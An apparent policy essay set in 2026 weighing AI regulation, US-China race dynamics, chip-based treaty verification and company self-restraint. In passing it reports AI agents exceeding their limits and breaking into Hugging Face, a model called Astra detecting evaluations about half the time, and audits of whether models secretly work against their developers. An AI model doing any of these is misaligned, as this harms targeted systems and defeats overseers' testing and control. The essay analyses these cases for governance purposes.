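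Companies have the opposite bias, since they keep the profits from a success but would pay for only part of a very large disaster. A cautious official may correct that bias or overcorrect it. The missing benefits are also easier to see with frontier models, because the few companies that build them are rich and well connected. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model in June 2026, people could see that it was gone. Politicians also see advantages in leniency, since Trump promised not to rein in superintelligence and Cruz blocked Warner's testing bill. McGinnis's argument therefore applies much better to a startup that never finds investors than to OpenAI.

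The argument also assumes that people will survive to blame officials for a disaster. An accident that kills 50 people can end an official's career, but if a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold officials responsible. Fear of blame may therefore make them too strict about small risks and too lenient about the largest one.

### Who would shape the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. Friedman writes that when an agency proposes rules, industry lobbyists usually flood it with comments, and the final version largely reflects what the biggest companies want, which can afford to comply when their smaller rivals can't. McGinnis wrote in 2023 that Sam Altman's OpenAI would cope with a licensing agency better than a startup would. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* raises the same concern about newer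 plans, and *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes years of intense lobbying for AI laws that would lead to capture or suppress open-source models.

Regulatory capture could make AI more dangerous as well as more expensive. If many products rely on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies know how to build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely enough for some safety research.

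Supporters of regulation usually reply that the law can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose their burdens only on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Frazier reports that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. A rule that covers only the largest training runs should do less damage to competition, since a startup without hundreds of thousands of chips can't compete at that level anyway.

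The lobbying record also fits the theory poorly. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 but called prior approval disastrous in 2025, a change he had little reason to make if licensing reliably protected OpenAI from competition. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that self-interested companies were among the opponents of SB 1047. Large companies seem to want weak rules at least as much as rules that exclude their rivals. A captured agency might therefore approve everything its main applicants built, which would be a different failure from the one McGinnis fears. Independent inspectors and published decisions would help guard against both failures.

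### AI as protection against other dangers

Slowing AI development might leave people more exposed to other threats. McGinnis says AI was crucial to the Covid response, from vaccines to remote work, and hopes it will help against climate change and asteroids. He also expects AI to counter AI's own dangers, such as by detecting disinformation written by other programs. The argument is most convincing for cybersecurity, where Narayanan and Kapoor think tools for finding software flaws generally help defenders more than attackers. A rule that kept such tools from most people could therefore make them less secure.

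Most of these benefits do not require the systems that restraint is meant to stop. McGinnis probably overstates AI's role in the Covid vaccines, which drew on decades of messenger RNA research. The AI that did help was specialised and far less capable than today's frontier models. Frazier, who is wary of regulation, distinguishes "powerful AI" from "boring AI" and would leave the vast majority of boring AI alone. Aguirre's narrower ban makes a similar distinction.

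The case for haste also depends on the size of the other dangers that a superintelligence might remove. If existential catastrophe from causes other than AI has a 0.1 percent chance each year, as Carlsmith supposes, a one-year delay would add only about 0.1 percentage points of risk, even if a superintelligence could remove those dangers completely. Avoiding that added risk would justify haste only if the delay reduced the risk from AI by less than that amount, or if the other dangers were much greater than Carlsmith supposes.

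### Waiting until the threat is closer

McGinnis takes distant catastrophes seriously because he accepts that people owe their grandchildren as much concern as their children, but he argues that regulators should wait until they understand the danger better. If the danger is distant, so are the mechanisms that will produce it, and nobody can yet describe what regulators should forbid. For example, Dean Ball said in his interview with Wiblin that future systems might learn on the job either by keeping very long records or by continually changing their own internal settings, and that the two designs would need completely different rules.

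This reasoning holds only while there is time to learn before acting. In 2023 McGinnis could reasonably believe there was, since even Altman did not want to license the chatbots of that time. If the danger had been two years away, the same reasoning would have supported building the agency at once, because hiring experts and writing rules takes years.

By late 2026 his judgement about timing had become hard to defend with confidence. Anthropic called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In November, Pachocki expected OpenAI's models to gain more transformative abilities after another fairly small improvement in prediction. Companies may exaggerate the power of their products, but METR has less reason to, and its researchers thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already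 crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. They still judged the current risk of catastrophe to be low. This evidence doesn't show that catastrophe is imminent, but it no longer supports planning as if regulators had plenty of time.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their minds. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they answer an argument that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restrictions on what companies may release. Downes, an education writer who disagrees with them, quotes their three objections: such measures act on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, burden people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. These objections would apply even if the danger were near. But waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule when the harm might be irreversible.

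The summer's events also tested a prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and tries to steal them, and they expected its owners to respond with "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI staff saw agents exceed their limits in May and June 2026, but the company let its tests continue. The comparison is imperfect, because Narayanan and Kapoor were describing how organisations adopt products and OpenAI was running an experiment. Still, their argument relies on people noticing early misbehaviour and acting on it, and in this case the response came too late.

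McGinnis's own test now supports some regulation. Officials know what caused several failures, including badly isolated test environments and warnings that never reached senior staff. They could write rules about those failures without predicting how future systems will be designed. Amodei moved in this direction during 2026. He had wanted to start with transparency laws and use the resulting evidence to write binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* found that plan hard to reconcile with how soon he expected the danger. By June he was asking for a power to block models.

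### Whether acting too early is as bad as acting too late

People who favour restraint often reply that too much regulation is the safer mistake, because a government can repeal a law but may not get a second chance if it regulates too little. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, the AI researcher Katja Grace applies similar reasoning to timing. She argues that a government can't stop development at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, and that by the time everyone is confident of the danger, it will be very late to start. She adds that an early pause would build the mechanisms and experience needed to stop again, so it would be useful even if the models at the time were fairly safe.

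Bostrom fears instead that people would find an early pause pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered. One commenter on Grace's article doubted that the Covid restrictions had made the public more willing to accept restrictions in another pandemic, and another put the chance that an early pause would help a later one at about even. A third thought the sudden US controls on an Anthropic model showed that the government could act quickly after a scare. The controls are some evidence against Grace's claim that stopping takes a long time, although withdrawing one model from the public is much easier than halting research inside several companies.

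The gap between the two mistakes is also smaller than the simple version of the reply suggests. Winter and Bullock observe that regulation is hard to reverse once an agency and an industry have adapted to it, and a later repeal does not help people who died while a cure was delayed. Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. The gap is still large for anyone who thinks human extinction from AI is a serious possibility, but for someone who puts the probability close to zero, the ordinary harms of bad regulation are greater.

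### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for either case. They think AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, but nobody knows what it will be able to do. An unprepared government might then regulate in a panic, which would harm the companies as well as the public.

Winter and Bullock's first priority is information. Developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a federal agency in confidence, and outside auditors would later check that the companies followed their own plans. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by their estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who report a serious danger even when no one has broken the law, as a bill from Senator Chuck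 Grassley would. Governments would pay for more testing and set up secure ways to share the results with allies.

Narayanan and Kapoor support many of the same measures as part of resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. These include reporting AI failures, protecting whistleblowers and building technical expertise in government. They say these policies are useful however AI develops. They also tentatively favour wide access to open models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so the two camps agree only in part.

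Winter and Bullock play down the drawbacks of preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless is still worth the expense if it might help with the most important invention in history. That reasoning would justify almost any expense, and it doesn't help in choosing between two measures that both might help. An agency built to prepare for regulation may also look for something to regulate, as McGinnis would expect.

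Information alone would not stop a dangerous model. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might one day be insufficient, and they prefer rules that take effect only when triggered, which suggests a remedy. Congress could let a regulator block models only after specified evidence of danger appeared, and require it to give up that power after a fixed period. Officials would then not have to improvise with export controls, and developers would know in advance what could trigger the restriction.

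Winter and Bullock present their programme as the politically realistic choice, but even its cheapest part, reporting requirements, has met resistance. AI companies did not object to the basic idea of the Biden reporting rule, but some conservatives objected to its legal basis, and the government abandoned it after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

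## Rival states, treaties and the risks of a pause

Congress can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. Opponents of restraint therefore argue that an American slowdown would let China take the lead without reducing the danger to the world. An article in Mint argues more broadly that even a feasible pause could not last because the United States and China are desperate not to fall behind each other.

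How much a country loses by slowing down alone depends on the size of its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt. The United States could spend those months on safety work and still be level with China at the end, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expected the next developer to catch up in a couple of years, so a longer pause would require other countries to join.

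### The race as a game

Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each believes that the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither hurries. To model this as a game, we can assume that each country values extinction at 0 and a surviving world at 100 if it leads, 40 if its rival leads, and 70 if they share it. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The third column of the table shows the resulting values. The fourth column keeps the same preferences but assumes much safer AI, with extinction risks of 5, 10 and 1 percent.

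| This country | Its rival | Value if AI is very dangerous | Value if AI is fairly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 63 | 69 |
| Races | Waits | 50 | 95 |
| Waits | Races | 16 | 36 |
| Races | Races | 33 | 66 |

If AI is fairly safe, a country does better by racing whether its rival waits (95 against 69) or races (66 against 36). Both countries therefore race, although both would prefer to wait together, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In this case, the opponents of restraint are right that a country shouldn't stop unless something binds its rival to stop too.

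If AI is very dangerous, racing is still best if the rival races. But if the rival waits, waiting is better (63 against 50), because even the winner of a race would face a 50 percent risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. Each country will then wait without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these values, waiting is better if the chance that the rival waits is above about 57 percent. Carlsmith warns that a country can cause its rival to defect by assuming that it will.

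A moderate risk may not be enough to produce a stag hunt. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade both governments to stop. But if the winner of a race faces a 10 percent risk, and the risk falls to 1 percent if both countries wait, the incentive to race can remain. Racing against a rival that waits is worth 90, while waiting is worth only 69. Waiting would be better only if the country valued a shared world at more than about 91. So the two sides may disagree about the value of leadership as well as about the danger.

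Leaders may see no great danger in advanced AI. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). A government that holds this view has little reason to pause, even if inspectors could prove that its rival had paused.

### What inspectors can count

Most treaty proposals start with chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to make. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the inspectors' work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones.

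Monitoring known chips is the most manageable part of verification. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, and rerun some of its declared work to check the results. If doubts remained, they could cut the power. Tracking new chips is also feasible for now, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory these processors use.

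Hidden chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner but identified the sites of only 15 percent. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more, but it would still miss perhaps a million chips.

Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. Such a site needs a cooling plant far too large for an ordinary building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records would not identify a 100-chip site, since millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to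 detect smaller sites, but a government that deliberately hid a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have enough computing power to train an advanced model. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, about half an H100's peak rate, the site could complete a training run of 10^24 operations in a little over two days and one of 10^26 in under eight months. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the hidden project would also need Anthropic's methods, which inspectors can't count.

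As AI methods improve, hidden chips become more useful. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. If methods instead improved sixfold a year, the rate that weakens a fixed compute cap, the same projects would need about 15 and 31 months. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites, which are harder to find. A pause or a cap might slow this improvement, but automated research could speed it up.

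Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could interview many of them and track their jobs. They concede that a few researchers using ordinary computers to try a completely different approach might escape notice. Carlsmith thinks that surveillance thorough enough to rule out secret research would be frightening in itself. But he expects limits on computing could hold for at least a few years.

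### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out a fifteen-article draft treaty, with the United States and China as the first members. The treaty would ban the development of superintelligence and enforce the ban through much lower limits on training and hardware.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^22 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve and monitor it |
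| Training a model | More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | More than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | They must move to a monitored site |

By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the draft's limit. Aguirre's plan and one that Miotti co-wrote would prohibit only runs above 10^27. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will make the models trained within the limit more capable. Current models could stay in use under the draft.

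Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the rate assumed above, would need about four years to complete a prohibited run. The chip limit therefore leaves a wide margin of safety, but a cluster at the limit is hundreds of times smaller than any that satellites can reliably detect. Enforcement near the limit would depend on sales records, informants and inspections.

A weakness of the inspection rules is that the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. A government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request, up to 20 times a year, but a council would first have to approve each inspection unanimously, and those two countries would be its first members. To compensate, the draft has both countries use their own intelligence services to check compliance, and it provides for asylum for informants.

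A government would have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. If nothing else worked, members could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, and during that time the others could act to prevent it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

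The threat of attack might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear power could start a catastrophic war. Carlsmith recognises this danger but thinks a treaty may still need the threat as a last resort, in case a member expels the inspectors. He suggests that countries could build approved data centres where their rivals could easily strike them.

Approving further development would be harder than stopping it. To judge whether a new system was safe, an international body might need to see the developer's most valuable secrets. If some of its staff secretly worked for a rival government, those secrets could reach that government's hidden projects and shorten the time the treaty could gain. Carlsmith hopes that AI-assisted inspection or a more neutral body might help, but considers the risk of leaks a significant obstacle. That risk also makes a simple halt easier to negotiate than the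 series of checkpoints he would prefer.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Supporters of a treaty point out that rival governments already accept inspections of their most dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material and checks them with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Mauricio Baker, who argues that with preparation, AI inspection could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control.

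Sceptics can cite the same history. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the nuclear system took decades to build and still has significant gaps. MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which is why its draft concentrates on hardware. Unlike a stock of plutonium, a stock of chips also becomes several times more powerful each year as training methods improve.

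Scher and colleagues hold that a single escape from a superintelligence treaty would be too many, so by their own standard an AI treaty would also have to work better than the nuclear system it is modelled on. When intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium production in North Korea, the IAEA demanded a special inspection, but North Korea still built a bomb, a failure the world has so far survived.

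Biological weapons are a closer parallel than nuclear weapons for research on algorithms. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years despite the treaty banning them. Carlsmith notes that the treaty lacked effective verification. The nuclear precedent is therefore encouraging for efforts to count chips, but much less so for efforts to restrict research on algorithms.

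### "Pause to do what?"

In September 2026, Senator Sanders called for an immediate pause and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Patel objected that pausing then would increase the risk of an AI takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" According to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel would support a pause just before AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, so that developers could make sure those systems were well monitored, aligned and able to align their successors.

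Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, answers that the time would go into alignment research. He thinks the question had no good answer in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He wants slower progress rather than a halt, which puts him closer to Patel than to Sanders on this point.

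Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades. They doubt that early AGI systems could solve the alignment problem quickly, or that people could trust the systems that tried. They would consider lifting the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares would use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve the problem. Carlsmith expects that to take more than ten years, probably longer than a treaty would hold. He would have AI systems do most of the research, so his pause would have to leave them enough computing power.

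Patel's question has answers, but they require incompatible kinds of pause. Amodei's and Carlsmith's answers depend on studying capable models, while MIRI would prohibit most of the training that produces them. A call to stop immediately doesn't specify which kind of pause to adopt, and that choice determines how long the pause must last and what it must allow.

### Stored-up computing power and lost investment

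Patel also argued that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a pause, creating unused potential known as an overhang. If the number of chips doubled and training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after a two-year pause developers could train a model with the equivalent of 36 times as much computing as before (2² × 3²). Without the pause, they would have made the same gain in smaller steps, giving people a chance to notice problems along the way.

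Governments could prevent a sudden jump by lifting the limits in stages, restricting chip production or slowing research on efficiency. These measures work only if the pause ends in an orderly way. If one country leaves and the pause collapses, the others will want to use everything they have at once. Scher and colleagues propose letting existing chips keep running approved AI, which would preserve many benefits but allow a country that breaks the treaty to move quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take ten years or more if governments dismantled the chips and the factories.

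A pause might also drive investors away permanently. Data centres take years to pay for themselves, and few people would finance one if they expected governments to forbid the models it was built for. Losing their investment would delay medical and economic benefits, and it could shrink the budgets that pay for safety research. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But if investment collapsed, companies would stop accumulating chips, so a pause is unlikely to produce both the worst overhang and the worst loss of investment.

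### Who would hold the power

Whoever decides which computers may run, and for what, could become extremely powerful. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj argues that control of the world's computing supply could create a permanent authoritarian society. A slowdown might therefore replace one risk of irreversible disaster with another.

Scher and colleagues reply that unrestrained development is more dangerous in this respect, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. Their comparison is fair if someone is about to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners. It is less convincing to people who think superintelligence is far away, since they would have to accept tracking of chips and researchers now to prevent a distant concentration of power.

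A regulator inside one country can approve AI systems without building any, much as aviation officials certify aircraft they don't make. Carlsmith fears that regulators and developers would not stay separate internationally, where no neutral authority exists. The greatest danger would come from a single project or country that kept developing AI while forbidding everyone else to. A treaty that also bound its enforcers would be safer, and he suggests adding expiry dates and independent oversight bodies.

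A pause could also help authoritarian governments catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so they can shape the rules for it, and that their advantage in computing power gives them a substantial lead. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit that a pause carries this risk. A treaty could in principle keep every country at its current level of AI capability, but MIRI's draft treaty would give up the American lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

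In the game above, a country that considers a rival-led world as bad as extinction would give it a value of 0 instead of 40. Waiting together would still be better than racing alone if AI is very dangerous. But the country would need to think its rival at least 66 percent likely to wait, up from 57 percent, before waiting itself. Fear of authoritarian rule is therefore a reason to demand stronger inspections, and it rules out an agreement only if inspections can't provide that much confidence.

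Amodei wants democracies to coordinate first and then approach authoritarian governments as far as possible. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that a closed group of states will struggle to achieve verification and legitimacy, and that a biological weapon or an uncontrolled AI system would also harm countries outside the group. This is a good objection to coordinating only among democracies, but they could still agree on common standards while negotiating with China.

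### The American and Chinese governments in late 2026

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September, called for cooperation with China on the pace of AI and for continued limits on selling it advanced chips. In response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The Los Angeles Times quoted Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like to the Chinese government while the United States was restricting its access to computing power. The chip limits preserve the American lead but make it harder to convince China that a slowdown is not meant to hold it back.

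Despite the public hostility, officials from the two countries held their first AI dialogue before Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi said AI development should always remain under human control (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

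The US and Chinese governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical, though the American one refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese one refers to AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The quoted terms set no limit on AI development.

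The details of the channel were still undecided in October. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Even this process might be too slow, since OpenAI took nine days to recognise the agents attacking Hugging Face as its own and would have had nothing to report until then.

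Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. He still expected dialogue to help each government understand the risks and to build some confidence. MIRI's proposed path to a treaty includes secure channels between officials near the start, followed by advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods.

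## Whether companies can restrain themselves

An AI company can slow down its own work without a treaty or statute. Its staff also know its models better than any official does. When OpenAI and Anthropic argued over whether prediction loss was a good basis for a limit, both relied on figures from their own internal tests. A company can also tighten a limit within days of discovering a new danger, whereas Congress failed to agree on a safety bill throughout 2026.

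Amodei thinks competition can even spread good practices, an effect he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field.

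The usual objection is that companies' incentives work against restraint. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, argues in a podcast episode that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. All of them may agree that a slowdown would be safer, yet none wants to slow down first. Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company may know exactly where it ought to stop and still have good commercial reasons to carry on, so better knowledge doesn't solve this problem.

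This pressure has affected the companies' written policies. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's current safety policy drops an earlier commitment to slow down or stop, even alone, if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin complained about this, among other things. Amodei responded by listing choices Anthropic had made, including delaying a model called Mythos and supporting limits on chip exports, and thezvi agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making them.

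OpenAI has also accepted a delay for the sake of safety. In 2026 it paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But Astra detected around half the time that it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company was willing to pause training for a few weeks but not to withhold a model until somebody had shown that it was safe.

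### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on automated AI research. It warns that capabilities may grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing this work, but does not ask any employer to slow down.

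The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. These four could order, or at least press for, a slowdown at their own companies, so their signatures are good evidence that they consider the disadvantages of slowing alone too great. The signatures are weaker evidence that they are right, because competitive pressure is also a convenient excuse. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

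Amodei made a more specific proposal on 12 September. His essay argued for acting then because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
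2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and President Trump opposed the slowdown (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

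These endorsements committed nobody to a slower pace, because a company can take only the first step alone, and that step involves inspection. Amodei does not rely on companies' goodwill for the other steps. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls regulation the most effective method of pacing AI development because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

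### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for four layers of control. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the layers in order.

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways.
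2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

Layers two to four exist mainly to get bad news to people who can act on it. A board committee that received regular reports might have asked about the message board that OpenAI staff saw weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

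The signatories were Huang, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word and gives no agency the power to enforce it. It also establishes no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company picks its own. The auditor's report goes to the board, and the company does not have to publish it. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down.

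Some of the accord's steps were also ones the companies had already taken or promised, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The best defence of the accord is that it may be a first draft of a law. It says "it may make sense to codify these steps", and legislators would find it easier to require audits that the largest companies already undergo.

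The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal safety team |
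| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The dates make broken promises easier to notice, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no date to finish by, so a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models.

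### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company will hesitate to slow down if it doesn't know whether its rivals are doing the same, and outsiders with access to each company could tell it. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. However, bank supervisors have legal authority, while an AI company invites its evaluators and negotiates what they may see.

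Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more open of the two that exist so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes its terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of their conditions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
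| Who they are | Six METR employees with company computers and office space | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Models, code, data and monitoring records that an agreed assessment needs |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything outside the agreed scope |
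| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto | It varies: Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined items, and METR may publicly question each removal | In Apollo's case, confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |

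METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mostly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi objects that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that Amodei had named as a central task for evaluators.

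The rules on talking to staff may matter most. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. These rules keep rumours out of the reports, but they could also discourage the kind of employee who saw the message board in May from approaching Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

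As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports. The companies reasonably fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals, but outsiders often need the same information to judge a model's risk.

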